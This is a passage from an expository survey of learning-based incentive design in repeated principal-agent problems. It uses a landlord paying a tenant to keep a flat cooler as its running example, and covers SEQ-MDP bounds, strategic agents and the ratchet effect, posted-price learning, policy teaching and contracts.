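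Their proof has a gap because it counts only the excess payment, and an accepted offer for a warmer setting also costs the landlord more in heating. With many small offers, a landlord who followed the policy literally could spend months lowering her offers for a warm setting that was never worth it, and waste more than the bound allows. She can avoid this by stopping when the next action would cost more than her best known deal even at the smallest offer. Then, for every action she tests, $c_n+\delta_1$ is at most the cost of the best deal overall, so an accepted offer of $\delta_k$ wastes at most $\delta_k-\delta_1$. The SEQ-MDP rule allows her to stop this way, so the bound still holds.

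The number of rounds, $H$, does not appear in the bound. The landlord's extra cost is at most €130 whether the tenant stays for ten months or a hundred, so the most it can average is €13 a month over ten months and €1.30 over a hundred. A principal that expects a long relationship can therefore use the approximation and avoid the ever-growing loss of the short-sighted landlord in the previous section.

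The bound stays fixed because the list of offers is fixed and contains every threshold. In Scheid and colleagues' model, a threshold can be any number between 0 and 1, and the principal must also learn what each action is worth to itself. The principal uses about $\log_2 T$ of the $T$ rounds for a binary search on each action, then uses a standard learning algorithm to choose among the actions. For three actions and 1,000 rounds, the search takes about 30 rounds. The search must be more precise when there are more rounds, because any remaining error adds to the principal's losses in every later round. Finer offers also raise the bound in Reddi and Brunskill's model. If the offers are $1/K, 2/K,\dots,1$, the sum in their bound is $(K-1)/2$, which grows with $K$.

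### The simulations

Reddi and Brunskill tested SEQ-MDP on simulated agents. The default action cost the principal 2 per round, alternative action $n$ cost $(n/N)^\eta$, and the offers were $k/K$ for $k$ from 1 to $K$. For each run, they drew one combination of thresholds uniformly at random from those that fitted the ranking, then added up the principal's costs over up to 20 rounds. They averaged 1,000 runs and repeated this ten times to see how much the averages varied. Their main results use $\eta=1$, which spaces the action costs evenly, but values from 0.75 to 1.25 gave similar results.

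They compared SEQ-MDP with the exact optimal policy and two simpler methods. A *greedy* principal minimises only the current round's expected cost, as the short-sighted landlord did. A *diagnose-and-act* principal uses something like binary search to find the threshold of every action, then pays for the cheapest deal in every remaining round.

The greedy method came very close to the optimum with few rounds, but did significantly worse as the number of rounds grew. The diagnose-and-act method did badly with few rounds, when it could run out before finishing its search, and improved with more. Reddi and Brunskill expect it to approach the optimum when the number of rounds is very large. SEQ-MDP did well throughout. With three alternative actions and five offers, its costs were indistinguishable from the optimal policy's, both on the chart and statistically.

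In this case, 35 combinations of thresholds fit the ranking. If they are equally likely, a principal that knew the right one would pay about 1.08 per round on average. The greedy principal starts by offering 1 for the cheapest action, which the agent is certain to accept. This offer costs $1/3+1$, or about 1.33, while every other offer has an expected cost of at least 1.5. But because acceptance was certain, the principal learns nothing from it, so it makes the same offer in every round and overpays by about 0.26 each time.

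For the same case, the bound on SEQ-MDP's extra cost is

$$(0+0.2+0.4+0.6+0.8)+3\left(2-\tfrac13\right)=2+5=7.$$

The bound of 7 is far larger than the gap in the simulations, which was too small to detect. The bound is loose because it has to cover an agent that refuses once for every action and accepts every offer size along the way, and it compares each of those rounds with the cheapest possible deal. It doesn't guarantee that SEQ-MDP beats the greedy method within 20 rounds, since the greedy principal overpays by only about 5.1 in that time. That guarantee starts at about 28 rounds, which is longer than any of the simulations. The evidence that SEQ-MDP works well over short horizons therefore comes from the simulations, not the theorem.

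SEQ-MDP was slightly worse than optimal with five alternative actions and three offers, though still much better than the simpler methods. Reddi and Brunskill suggest that the $3^5=243$ combinations of thresholds were too many for the number of rounds. However, the ranking leaves only 21 of these, fewer than the 35 in the case where SEQ-MDP matched the optimum. A more likely reason is that the principal had to work through five actions in order and might have to risk a refusal on each.

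When there are many actions and few offers, the opposite order may work better. The principal starts with the most expensive alternative action and the smallest offer, raises the offer until the agent accepts, and then moves on to cheaper actions. This risks up to $K$ refusals instead of $N$. Reddi and Brunskill give a bound of $K(c_{N+1}-c_1)+\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_N-c_i)$ for this method but only outline the proof. With five actions and three offers, the bound is 7.4, compared with 10 for the original order. With three actions and five offers, the original order has the lower bound, 7 compared with 9.3.

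SEQ-MDP also saved a lot of computing time. Reddi and Brunskill plot planning times for 20 rounds on two charts, without giving exact figures. The first chart covers three actions and up to seven offers, and its time axis ends at 140 seconds. The second covers four offers and up to five actions, and its time axis ends at 2,000 seconds. The exact method therefore probably needed about two minutes in the slowest case on the first chart and about half an hour on the second, while the time for SEQ-MDP grew much more slowly. This matches the formulas, since with four offers, going from four actions to five multiplies the exact method's $K^{2N+1}$ by 16 but SEQ-MDP's $N^2K^4$ by only about 1.6.

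These experiments compare planning methods on simulated agents that all obeyed the model's assumptions, so they can't show whether real tenants or patients would respond as the model predicts. The principal also planned with the exact distribution from which Reddi and Brunskill drew the thresholds, so the experiments didn't test the effect of a wrong prior. A method that relies heavily on its prior might lose more from a wrong one than diagnose-and-act, which checks every threshold.

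### When preferences change

A tenant may want less money for a cool flat in May than in January. To model this, Reddi and Brunskill let the threshold change at certain times. At each of these times, the threshold stays the same with probability $\lambda_0$, moves up by $d$ steps on the list of offers with probability $\lambda_1$, or moves down by $d$ steps with probability $\lambda_2$. If there are at most $L$ such times and only one alternative action, they show that an MDP with $O(K^{2(L+1)})$ states can represent the problem, even over an infinite horizon.

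If the principal knows in advance when the threshold might change, those times divide the relationship into $L+1$ periods, each with a fixed threshold. The agent's answers in a period narrow that period's threshold to one of $O(K^2)$ ranges. The principal can work out its current belief from the $L+1$ ranges and the probabilities of each shift, so there are $O(K^{2(L+1)})$ states. With no changes, this gives the $O(K^2)$ states of the ordinary single-action problem. With 20 offers, one possible change gives about 160,000 states and two give about 64 million, ignoring constant factors. Reddi and Brunskill believe much smaller approximations would work nearly as well because each change is small, but they do not test this.

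Suppose the landlord has established that the tenant's threshold for 20°C is €20. In spring it may move once, up or down by €10 with probability 0.2 each. She will discover a rise as soon as the tenant refuses €20, but she won't notice a fall, because the tenant will keep accepting. After one more acceptance, there is a one-in-four chance that €10 would be enough. By the calculation in the previous section, testing €10 is worthwhile only if more than six months remain. A landlord who never tests may overpay for years, because each acceptance seems to confirm that her offer is right.

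A later paper, *Learning to Price Against a Moving Target* (Worah, 2021), allows for more frequent changes. It studies a seller facing a buyer whose hidden valuation drifts slowly, and proves matching upper and lower bounds on the seller's lost revenue. Because a price just above the valuation loses the whole sale, even a slight drift can turn an almost perfect price into a bad one. A landlord who offers exactly the tenant's threshold runs the same risk.

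*Learning to Incentivize in Repeated Principal-Agent Problems with Adversarial Agent Arrivals* (2025) allows the agent's type to change every round. With $M$ types and $T$ rounds, a principal that pays for one action at a time has a worst-case loss, relative to a benchmark policy, that grows at least like $\sqrt{MT}$. This holds even if each round's type is drawn at random with the same probabilities. Four times as many rounds then mean at least about twice the loss, whereas a principal facing one agent with fixed thresholds can stop paying to learn once it has found the best deal.

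## What if the agent looks ahead or is still learning?

Unlike the myopic tenant, a *strategic* agent considers how its answer now affects later offers, so it may refuse a payment that would leave it better off today. Reddi and Brunskill prove two theorems about policies that, like the landlord's, raise the offer after a refusal and lower it after an acceptance. The agent does best by answering truthfully when there is only one round, but it may do better by answering untruthfully over longer horizons.

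### What one refusal can earn

In the ten-month example, with amounts in units of €10, a month at 23°C costs the landlord 5 and a month at 20°C costs her 1 plus the payment. She first offers 2. Suppose the tenant's threshold is 1, so anything above 1 is surplus.

An honest tenant accepts the 2 and earns a surplus of 1. The landlord then tries 1, the tenant accepts again, and the offer stays at 1. The tenant's total surplus over ten months is 1.

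If the tenant refuses the first offer instead, the landlord concludes that the threshold is 3 and offers 3 in each of the remaining nine months. The tenant earns a surplus of 2 each month, or 18 in total. The landlord's cost rises from 21 to 41.

Accepting the first offer and refusing the second gives the tenant 9, because the landlord then settles on 2 for the last eight months. A tenant whose threshold is 2 also gains by refusing the first offer, earning 9 instead of nothing. A tenant whose threshold is 3 would refuse it anyway. So every tenant who looks ahead refuses the first offer, and the landlord learns nothing from the answer. She pays 41 whichever tenant she has, which is 1 more than if she had offered 3 from the start.

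Two months are enough for the problem to appear. A tenant with a threshold of 2 who accepts 2 in the first month gets the same offer in the second and has no surplus in either. If the tenant refuses the first offer, the second is 3, and accepting it gives a surplus of 1.

Economists call this the *ratchet effect*. In the textbook case, a factory that beats its target gets a higher target the next year, so its manager holds back. The tenant likewise hides that a cool flat is only a minor hardship, because the landlord would pay less if he knew. Sellers face the same problem when they base a customer's next price on past purchases. *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) cites evidence that advertisers in search auctions behave strategically and that the seller earns less as a result.

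The tenant has to know or guess how the landlord will react. But to test a guess, the tenant gives up a surplus of only 1 for a possible 18.

Reddi and Brunskill acknowledge that their reduction to an MDP no longer works with a strategic agent, because its refusals don't rule out any thresholds. They leave it to future work to design policies that such an agent can't exploit.

### Promising not to learn

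The landlord's simplest remedy is to commit to one offer for all ten months, whatever the tenant does. Refusing can't raise the offer, so the tenant has no reason to turn down a payment worth having. The best fixed offer is 2, the same as in the one-month problem.

| Policy over ten months | Average cost with an honest tenant | Average cost with a forward-looking tenant |
|---|---|---|
| Learn, starting at 2 | 31.33 | 41 |
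| Always offer 2 | 36.67 | 36.67 |
| Always offer 3 | 40 | 40 |

Commitment costs the landlord 5.33, or about €53, if the tenant would have been honest anyway, and saves her 4.33 if the tenant looks ahead. So she would want to commit if she thought the chance of her tenant looking ahead was above 55%.

No cleverer plan would do better on average against a tenant as patient as she is. Under any plan, each type of tenant ends up with some number of cool months and a total payment. Dividing both by ten turns the plan into a one-month deal, possibly involving chance, that gives the tenant the same reasons to lie. The cheapest such deal is a plain offer of 2. Amin and colleagues note that economists had already proved the corresponding result for sales, where a seller who knows the distribution of buyers' values can't gain by basing prices on past behaviour if the buyer looks ahead and can respond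 strategically.

The promise is hard to keep, though. If an honest tenant refuses 2 in the first month, the landlord knows that the threshold is 3, and she could save 1 in every remaining month by raising her offer. If the tenant accepts, she will be tempted to try 1. A tenant who expects her to change the offer still has a reason to refuse 2, so an informal promise may have little effect. A written agreement for the whole tenancy would be more convincing.

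### Learning from a buyer who comes back

More remedies come from research on the reverse problem, in which a seller doesn't know what customers will pay. Robert Kleinberg and Frank Thomson Leighton's *The Value of Knowing a Demand Curve* (2003) started research on how to learn from posted prices, according to the citation for the IEEE Computer Society's *Test of Time 2003 Award*. Their seller has an unlimited supply of an item, such as a song, and names a price to each buyer in turn. They measure the seller's *regret*, the expected revenue lost compared with a seller who knows how much buyers will pay and sets the best single price in advance.

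Kleinberg and Leighton analyse three cases: the buyers all have the same hidden value, their values are drawn at random from a fixed distribution, or an adversary chooses the values without seeing the prices. The first case corresponds to the IDP with one alternative action, and the search described earlier applies to it, with a loss proportional to $\log\log T$ over $T$ rounds.

When buyers' values are random, the seller loses much more revenue while learning, because the next buyer may accept a price that the last one refused. According to *Dynamic Pricing with Finitely Many Unknown Valuations* (2018), Kleinberg and Leighton showed that regret must then grow at least about as fast as $\sqrt T$, and gave an algorithm with regret of order $\sqrt{T\log T}$ under some conditions on demand.

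In all three cases each buyer appears only once, so no buyer gains by refusing a good price to bring down a later one. The same would be true of tenants if a landlord had a new one every month. Amin and colleagues study what happens when the same buyer keeps coming back, as advertisers do on the exchanges that sell ad space on web pages.

They first show that ordinary regret, which compares the seller's revenue with that of the best fixed price in hindsight, is a poor measure here because it takes the buyer's behaviour as given. Suppose a buyer who values the item highly accepts only prices close to zero. Any algorithm with low regret will soon offer such prices, which is the best it could have done given the buyer's answers. Similarly, the landlord's tenant refused 2 and accepted 3, so the best fixed offer in hindsight was 3, at a cost of 40. The landlord paid 41, so her regret is only 1.

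Amin and colleagues therefore define *strategic regret*, which compares the seller's revenue with what the best fixed price would have earned from a truthful buyer. A truthful tenant with a threshold of 1 would have cost the landlord 20, so her strategic regret is 21. This is much closer to what the tenant's refusal cost her.

Their remedies assume that the buyer is less patient than the seller. The buyer multiplies a surplus in round $t$ by $\gamma^{t-1}$, while the seller counts all revenue equally. The sum of the buyer's discount factors,

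$$T_\gamma=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1},$$

works as a measure of how far ahead the buyer looks. With $\gamma=0.9$ it never exceeds 10, however long the relationship lasts. Amin and colleagues defend the assumption for online advertising, where an advertisement for a film is almost worthless once the film has been out for a while. *On consistency of optimal pricing algorithms in repeated posted-price auctions* (2017) adopts it for the same reason. It's less obvious for a landlord. A tenant who plans to move out soon may be impatient, but one who plans to stay for years could care about next winter as much as she does.

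For a buyer with a fixed value between 0 and 1, the algorithm changes prices slowly. The seller starts at a price of 1 and, after each refusal, multiplies it by

$$\beta=\frac{\sqrt T}{1+\sqrt T}.$$

An acceptance leaves the price unchanged. With 10,000 rounds, each refusal lowers the price by only about 1%, so an impatient buyer soon finds that waiting costs more than it brings in. Once the buyer starts accepting, it's best for the buyer to accept in every later round. For a buyer with value $v$, the strategic regret is at most

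$$\sqrt T\left(4vT_\gamma+2v\log\frac1v\right)+v.$$

With $v=0.5$, $\gamma=0.9$ and 10,000 rounds, this comes to about 2,070 out of a possible revenue of 5,000. With a million rounds, it is about 20,700 out of 500,000, or 4%. The guarantee is therefore of little use when the interaction is short.

For example, suppose a tenancy lasts ten months, and the landlord starts at €10, adds €1 after each refusal and never lowers her offer. A patient tenant with a threshold of €10 does best to refuse five times and then accept €15 for five months, which earns €25 instead of the €180 from before. But the landlord has paid for five months of full heating, and a tenant who really needs €30 never receives a large enough offer.

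Amin and colleagues also prove that every seller algorithm has a worst-case strategic regret at least proportional to $T_\gamma$. If the buyer doesn't discount at all, $T_\gamma$ equals $T$, and the seller loses a constant share of the revenue however long the relationship lasts. There is still a gap between this lower bound and the upper bound of $T_\gamma\sqrt T$. *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2014) narrows it to a factor of about $\log T$ with an algorithm designed to deter the buyer from refusing prices below her value. The paper also shows that a broad family of algorithms that only lower the price, including the one above, cannot do better than order $\sqrt T$.

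If the buyer's value changes at random from round to round, the seller no longer learns much from a single acceptance. Amin and colleagues therefore divide the relationship into phases, each twice as long as the one before. The seller begins a phase by trying every price on a finite list a set number of times, then uses the price that earned the most for the rest of the phase. Answers in this later part don't affect future prices, so the buyer has no reason to lie there. Lying during the trials can still benefit the buyer, but the more trials there are, the more good purchases the buyer has to give up. A parameter $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 controls the number of trials, and the regret is of order $T^\alpha+T_\gamma^{1/\alpha}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. More trials waste more rounds but protect better against a patient buyer.

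### Acting on answers later

The principal can also wait before acting on an answer. Suppose a tenant has a threshold of 1 and values each month half as much as the one before. By refusing the first offer of 2, the tenant loses 1. If the landlord responds by offering 3 from the second month on, the tenant gains about 2 in today's terms from the refusal. If she keeps offering 2 until the end of the third month, and only then acts on the first answer, the gain is about 0.5, so the tenant accepts.

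Delay can't deter the tenant from refusing an offer that exactly equals the threshold. When the landlord later offers 1, the tenant has no surplus to lose by refusing, so even a faint hope of a higher offer is reason enough to refuse. To get an honest answer, the landlord has to leave the tenant some surplus. Economists use the term *information rent* for the surplus an agent earns from knowing something the principal doesn't.

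Wu, Zhong and Yang (2025), in *Learning to Lead*, use delay against an agent that is much harder to observe. In each round the agent has a randomly drawn private type that affects both parties' rewards. The agent reports a type, perhaps falsely, and then takes an action that the principal cannot see. The principal does not initially know either party's reward function or how patient the agent is, and it observes only the reports and its own rewards. The agent maximises its discounted total reward.

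The delay makes the agent behave almost as if it were myopic, so the principal can learn from its reports. Wu and colleagues represent each type's reward function as a unit vector and estimate the vector's angles. A procedure much like binary search splits the possible angles into sectors and uses the reports to estimate which sector is most likely. Another step matches the angles to complete vectors. The number of rounds this takes grows only with powers of $\log T$.

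The principal must then choose rules for the agent while the principal's estimates are still imperfect. It is optimistic about its own rewards, so it tries rules that might turn out well, and pessimistic about the agent's, so it avoids rules under which a small error would make lying attractive. The resulting strategic regret is of order $\sqrt T$, ignoring logarithmic factors. This doesn't contradict the lower bound for patient buyers, because Wu and colleagues assume that the agent's discount factor is below 1, which excludes a tenant who never discounts.

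### When the agent has yet to learn what it likes

Every agent so far has known its own preferences. A tenant who has never lived at 20°C might not know how unpleasant it is until they try it. An offer that gets them to try it can change their behaviour even after the payments stop.

Chen, Kung and colleagues (2011), in *Incentive Design for Adaptive Agents*, give a small example. An agent believes that the action the principal wants is worth 2 and that another action is worth 3. Either will turn out to be worth 10 once the agent has tried it. The principal can offer up to 2 per round. If it offers nothing in the first round, the agent tries the other action, discovers that it is worth 10, and never switches, because it believes the wanted action is worth at most 4 even with the payment. If the principal offers 2 for the wanted action in the first round, the agent tries that action and sticks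 with it. In the terms used for the landlord, the threshold starts at 1 and rises to 8 if the principal offers nothing in the first round. If the principal offers 2 in that round, the agent needs no further payment.

Chen and colleagues prove that when there is a fixed limit on the offer per round, it never helps the principal to pay the agent to try a rival action so that the agent discovers how disappointing it is. If a rival action is worth more to the agent than the wanted action plus the largest offer, the agent will try it anyway until its value falls. Paying for these trials can change their order but can't reduce the number needed. So the principal should offer the full amount for the wanted action every round. This brings about the first choice of the wanted action as early as possible, and the most choices of it over any fixed number of rounds. Even a principal that knows exactly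 how the agent's beliefs will change can't do better.

The result assumes that the agent doesn't anticipate later offers and updates its beliefs only about the action it has just taken. Unlike the landlord, the principal wants the agent to choose one action as often as possible and doesn't mind spending the limit each time. Chen and colleagues point out that the strategy can fail if the agent sometimes picks an action at random.

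With a single budget for the whole relationship, the principal has to decide when to spend it. Offering the whole budget for the wanted action is still the best way to get the agent to choose it once. For repeated choices, however, Chen and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee even a fixed fraction of what a fully informed principal would achieve. The principal might spend everything at once on an agent that would have accepted a hundredth of the amount each time, or spend slowly and miss the only moment when the agent was willing to switch. Randomizing doesn't solve the problem, and neither does seeing the agent's current values, because the principal still doesn't know how those values will change.

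Some knowledge of the agent helps a lot. Chen and colleagues study a case with two rounds, a budget of 1, and a familiar product that the agent values at 1. The agent's first impression of a new product and its later experience with it are both uniformly random between 0 and 1, and it averages the two. The best plan is to offer 4/9 in the first round and whatever remains in the second. The agent then chooses the new product 25/18 times on average, or about 1.39. An offer of 1/2 would be more likely to succeed in the first round, but it would leave less money for the second and would also win over agents with a worse first impression. So after a first success, the chance of a second is 3/4 with the larger offer, compared with 7/8 with the smaller one.

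### Two learners at once

The principal has a harder time learning what the agent wants when some of the agent's choices are mistakes. Dogan, Shen and Aswani (2023), in *When the Agent Learns Too*, model both parties as players of a *multi-armed bandit*, a problem in which a decision-maker learns the average reward of each action by trying it. The principal sees the agent's actions and its own rewards from them, but never the agent's rewards.

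Suppose a tenant who is still learning accepts €8 and later refuses €12 and €13. No fixed threshold fits these answers, so the landlord's old method of cutting off part of the range would fail. Dogan and colleagues' estimator instead finds the preferences that contradict the answers by the smallest total amount. Here any threshold from €12 to €13 gives a total mismatch of €5, and any other threshold gives a larger total.

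In some rounds the principal makes random offers, which become rarer over time. In the others, it picks the action that seems best and pays the estimated minimum needed to induce it, plus a safety margin that shrinks as the estimates improve. Dogan and colleagues assume that after an initial period the agent's chance of a mistake in round $t$ is at most a constant times $\sqrt{\log(2t)/t}$, without specifying how the agent learns. They show that one simple learning rule satisfies this assumption. The principal has to experiment more than the agent does, and it can't learn reliably until the agent has mostly learned which actions it prefers.

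Their regret compares the principal with one that knows all the average rewards and faces an agent that knows its own. The bound on this regret grows as about $T^{11/12}$, only slightly slower than $T$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, halving the bound on the average loss per round takes 4,096 times as many rounds. In simulations of contracts between an electricity company and an operator of home batteries, the estimates and payments did move towards the right values over as many as 40,000 hourly sessions, or more than four and a half years.

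Liu and Ratliff (2025), in *Principal-Agent Bandit Games with Self-Interested and Exploratory Learning Agents*, get much stronger bounds. Their agent tracks the average reward it has received from each action and picks the action with the highest sum of average reward and offered payment. The principal searches for the smallest payment that gets the agent to choose each action, and gradually drops the actions that look bad for the principal. Unusually, it still pays the agent to take the dropped actions now and then. This helps with later searches, probably because the extra trials make the agent's averages more stable. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, one more trial can move an average of 100 trials by at most about 0.01, so a payment that worked recently should still be nearly right.

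For an agent with $K$ actions that never experiments, the regret is of order $\sqrt{KT\log(KT)}$, and no algorithm can improve on this by more than a logarithmic factor. If the agent also experiments at random, with the same shrinking probability as in Dogan and colleagues' assumption, the principal repeats its searches and uses medians so that a few odd choices can't mislead it. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the regret bound is then of order $K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, compared with $\sqrt{KT}$ for the simpler agent in Dogan and colleagues' paper, which chooses correctly except when it experiments. Under these two bounds, halving the average regret per round would take about eight times as many rounds for the first agent and four times as many for the simpler one.

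Liu and Ratliff measure regret in each round against the best offer given the agent's current beliefs. This is a sensible benchmark for a principal that wants to avoid overpaying, but it treats the agent's mistakes as given. In Chen and colleagues' example, a principal that let the agent settle on the wrong action would do badly by this measure only in the first round. After that, the benchmark would simply incorporate the agent's new preference, although one small payment could have prevented it.

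These results about learning agents also assume that the agent acts on its current estimates. Dogan and colleagues concede that an agent could pretend to have learned something else and demand more money, and that a principal who never sees the agent's rewards cannot prevent this. They expect most agents in their applications to know too little about the principal to manipulate it. But the tenant in the ten-month example needed to know only that the landlord raises her offer after a refusal.

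## What if behaviour spans many states or cannot be seen?

In the earlier sections, the tenant made one choice a month, and the landlord could see it. In practice, heating a flat involves a chain of choices. A tenant who switches the radiators off at night wakes up in a cold flat and may then heat it harder, so an incentive to keep the flat cooler at night can make heating it in the morning more expensive. The landlord may also see only the gas bill, not the thermostat.

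### Paying for a pattern of behaviour

In *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation*, Zhang and Parkes (2008) let the agent act in an MDP. Each state $s$ gives the agent a reward $R(s)$ and the principal a reward $G(s)$. The principal can attach a payment $\Delta(s)\ge 0$ to any state, within a cap on each payment and a limit on the expected total. The agent then follows the best policy for $R+\Delta$. It plans ahead within the MDP but, like the myopic tenant, ignores how its behaviour might change later offers. Their example is a child walking home from school who would rather stay in the park. The parents can't make the child walk home, but they can promise a treat for doing so.

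This problem is hard even if the principal knows $R$. Once it has decided which policy it wants, it can find suitable payments with a linear program, which computers solve quickly. But Zhang and Parkes prove that finding the best policy within the spending limit is NP-hard, so there is probably no algorithm that is fast in every case. Suppose a tenant could adopt 20 energy-saving habits, each of which needs a certain payment and saves a certain amount of gas. A landlord with €50 to spend has to choose the set of habits that saves the most gas within her budget. This is the knapsack problem, which is known to be NP-hard.

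Zhang and Parkes solve the problem using a mixed-integer program with a yes-or-no variable for each action in each state. On a desktop computer of the time, solving it took about 20 seconds with 16 states and four to seven minutes with 20 states.

### What behaviour reveals about hidden rewards

If the principal doesn't know $R$, it can learn about it by watching the agent. An agent that follows policy $\pi$ must find the results of its chosen action in each state at least as good as those of any other action. Zhang and Parkes use a result of Ng and Russell (2000), who expressed this as

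$$(P_\pi-P_a)(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R\ \ge\ 0\qquad\text{for every action } a.$$

The matrix $P_a$ holds the probabilities of each next state if the agent takes action $a$, and $P_\pi$ holds them for the agent's actual policy. The vector $(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ lists the total discounted reward from each starting state. Each row of the inequality therefore means that the agent's own choice leads, on average, to a future at least as good as action $a$ would.

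Suppose the park is next to the child's home. Each round in the park is worth $p$, getting home is worth $h$ once, and the discount factor is 0.7. Staying in the park for good is worth $p/(1-0.7)=p/0.3$, so if the child stays, the parents can infer that $p/0.3\ge h$. They still can't work out how large a treat they need, because doubling both values would fit the behaviour equally well, and so would setting both to zero.

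An offer provides the missing scale. If the parents promise a treat worth $d$ at home and the child still stays, then $p/0.3\ge h+d$. If the child comes home, the inequality reverses. The difference $p/0.3-h$ is the child's acceptance threshold, and each answer rules out some of its possible values, as in an IDP. With more states, each response adds an inequality for every state and action, with $R+\Delta$ in place of $R$. The reward functions that satisfy all the inequalities form a region in a space with one dimension per state.

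The principal then repeats the following steps:

1. Pick a reward function in the region for which some affordable offer would produce a better policy than the best one so far.
2. Make that offer and watch what the agent does.
3. Add the new inequalities, and record the policy if it is an improvement.
4. Stop when no reward function left in the region would allow an improvement.

If the agent doesn't respond as predicted, the new inequalities rule out the guess and a small cube of reward functions around it. If it does, the principal's best result improves by at least a fixed amount $\kappa$. Each can happen only a limited number of times, so the search must end. In the experiments, the cube's sides are about 0.004 long, so the proof's limit on the number of rounds is enormous, but the actual searches were short. The best method for choosing guesses and offers averaged fewer than seven rounds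 at every problem size. It picks a guess well inside the region and an offer that would produce the desired policy by a wide margin, so a wrong prediction rules out a large part of the region.

Zhang and Parkes judge the search by its final policy and the number of rounds it takes. Unlike Reddi and Brunskill, they don't count what the principal loses during the search.

Payments are only one way to change what an agent does. Zhang and Parkes present policy teaching as a first step towards *environment design*, in which the principal may also add a door to a wall or a link to a website. In the flat, the landlord could fit thick curtains. If the curtains made 20°C more comfortable, the tenant's threshold would fall and the landlord could pay less every month.

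### When offers can depend on the past

*On the Complexity of Sequential Incentive Design* examines a principal that knows the possible types of agent but not which one it faces. The agent is again myopic. The principal must maximise the probability that the agent reaches a target state, whatever its type, while minimising the expected cost for the most expensive type. For example, a shop might use discounts to get a customer to buy a games console and then a game.

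It is easy to find a plan that works. The principal chooses a route to the target and, at each step, offers enough for the most demanding type. Finding the cheapest plan is much harder:

| What the principal may do | Difficulty of finding the cheapest plan |
|---|---|
| Adapt its offers to everything that has happened | PSPACE-hard |
| Fix the offers for each state in advance | NP-complete |
| Fix them in advance and pay for only one action per state | NP-complete |
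| Adapt its offers, when one type is always the most demanding | Polynomial time |

An adaptive principal can use each answer to work out the agent's type, so its plan may need a different offer for every possible history. Finding the best adaptive plan is PSPACE-hard, and the proof closely follows an older one for POMDPs. A fixed plan needs only one list of offers, and a computer can check its cost quickly. Finding the best list is still hard, even if no action has a random result.

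The easy case requires a *dominant type*, which has the highest acceptance threshold for every action in every state. The principal can plan as if it faced this type, and knowing the true type wouldn't reduce its worst-case cost. In the flat, the tenant who needs €30 is the dominant type, so a landlord who cares only about the worst case would offer €30 from the start. She would give up the average savings that Reddi and Brunskill's landlord gets by trying €20. If one possible tenant most dislikes cold mornings and another most dislikes cold evenings, there is no dominant type.

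### Offers that leave room for error

The smallest offer that can change the agent's behaviour often leaves it indifferent between two policies, so a small mistake about its preferences can make the offer fail. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an agent on a grid can walk to a goal worth 3 or a goal worth 2. The principal can place a reward of up to 1 on the way to the second goal. If it places the full amount, both routes are worth 3 to the agent. The principal gains 1 if the agent takes the second route and nothing otherwise, so the result depends on how the agent breaks the tie.

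With a budget of 1.2, the principal could place 1.1 on the route instead. The agent would then prefer that route even if it valued the payment at slightly less than 1.1. Wu and colleagues call this an *interior-point allocation*, because small changes to the payments in any direction leave the desired policy optimal for the agent. They prove that an optimal interior-point allocation exists whenever the principal could get its best result without spending the whole budget if the agent broke ties in its favour. A mixed-integer program can find this allocation.

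An interior-point allocation also gives some protection against an agent that makes mistakes. Let $\tau$ measure how random the agent's choices are, with 0 meaning perfectly rational. The principal is then sure of at least a fraction

$$1-\frac{2\tau\log|A|}{b(1-\gamma)}$$

of its best possible result, where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $b$ is how much the agent would lose by switching from its best policy to the next best. With five actions, $\gamma=0.9$ and $b=1$, the guarantee is about 97% for $\tau=0.001$ but only 68% for $\tau=0.01$. Above $\tau=0.031$, it guarantees nothing.

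A principal might also want to make an offer that different types of agent respond to differently. Wei, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Active Inference via Incentive Design*, suggest that an organisation could use such offers to tell employees from intruders. Their principal sees only noisy signs of where the agent is. It chooses payments to minimise the sum of its remaining uncertainty about the agent's type and a penalty for the size of the payments.

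Wei and colleagues tested this on a 10 × 10 grid with five types of agent, which differed in their goals and in how reliably they moved. The principal identified the right type 28.73% of the time without payments and 57.12% with them. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. They drew each guess at random according to the principal's final probabilities, so always naming the most likely type should do at least as well.

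### Paying for results

When the landlord sees only the bill, she can't promise €20 for keeping the flat at 20°C, because she can't check whether the tenant has done it. She needs a contract that bases the payment on the bill.

In the standard model, which Dütting and colleagues set out in their survey, action $i$ costs the agent $e_i$ and leads to outcome $j$ with probability $q_{ij}$. The contract pays $w_j$ after outcome $j$. Both parties care only about their average gain, so neither minds risk. A contract that is meant to bring about action $i$ has to meet three conditions:

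- *Incentive compatibility* means that action $i$ gives the agent at least as much, on average, as any other action.
- *Participation* means that the agent does at least as well as by turning the contract down.
- *Limited liability* means that no payment is negative, so the agent never has to pay the principal.

The cheapest contract for action $i$ is the solution to a linear program:

$$\begin{aligned}
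\text{minimise}\quad & \sum_j q_{ij}w_j\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_j q_{ij}w_j-e_i\ \ge\ \sum_j q_{kj}w_j-e_k\quad\text{for every other action } k,\\
& w_j\ge 0\quad\text{for every outcome } j.
\end{aligned}$$

The model includes an action that costs the agent nothing. Under limited liability, the agent can't lose by taking it, so the program needs no separate participation constraint. The principal solves the program once for each action and picks the action that gives it the highest payoff.

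Some actions cannot be brought about this way. Suppose lowering the thermostat and switching off the bedroom radiator give the same odds of every possible bill, but the tenant minds switching off the radiator less. Any payment based on the bill then rewards both equally, so the tenant will never choose to lower the thermostat.

### A contract for the flat

Suppose the month's gas bill is either €50 or €110. The low bill has probability 5/6 at 20°C and 1/6 at 23°C. The average bills are then €60 and €100, as before. The tenant needs €20 to put up with 20°C.

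Paying anything after a high bill would only make 23°C more attractive, so the landlord pays $w$ after a low bill and nothing after a high one. The tenant chooses 20°C if

$$\tfrac56 w-20\ \ge\ \tfrac16 w,$$

which means that $w$ must be at least €30. If the tenant is indifferent at exactly €30, the model assumes they choose what the landlord prefers. She pays €30 five times out of six, or €25 on average, and her total cost is €85. If she could see the thermostat, it would be €80.

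The extra €5 is what the tenant could earn by keeping the flat at 23°C and hoping for a mild month. Without limited liability, the landlord could avoid paying it, for example by paying €25 after a low bill and charging the tenant €5 after a high one. On average, the tenant would then receive €20 at 20°C and nothing at 23°C.

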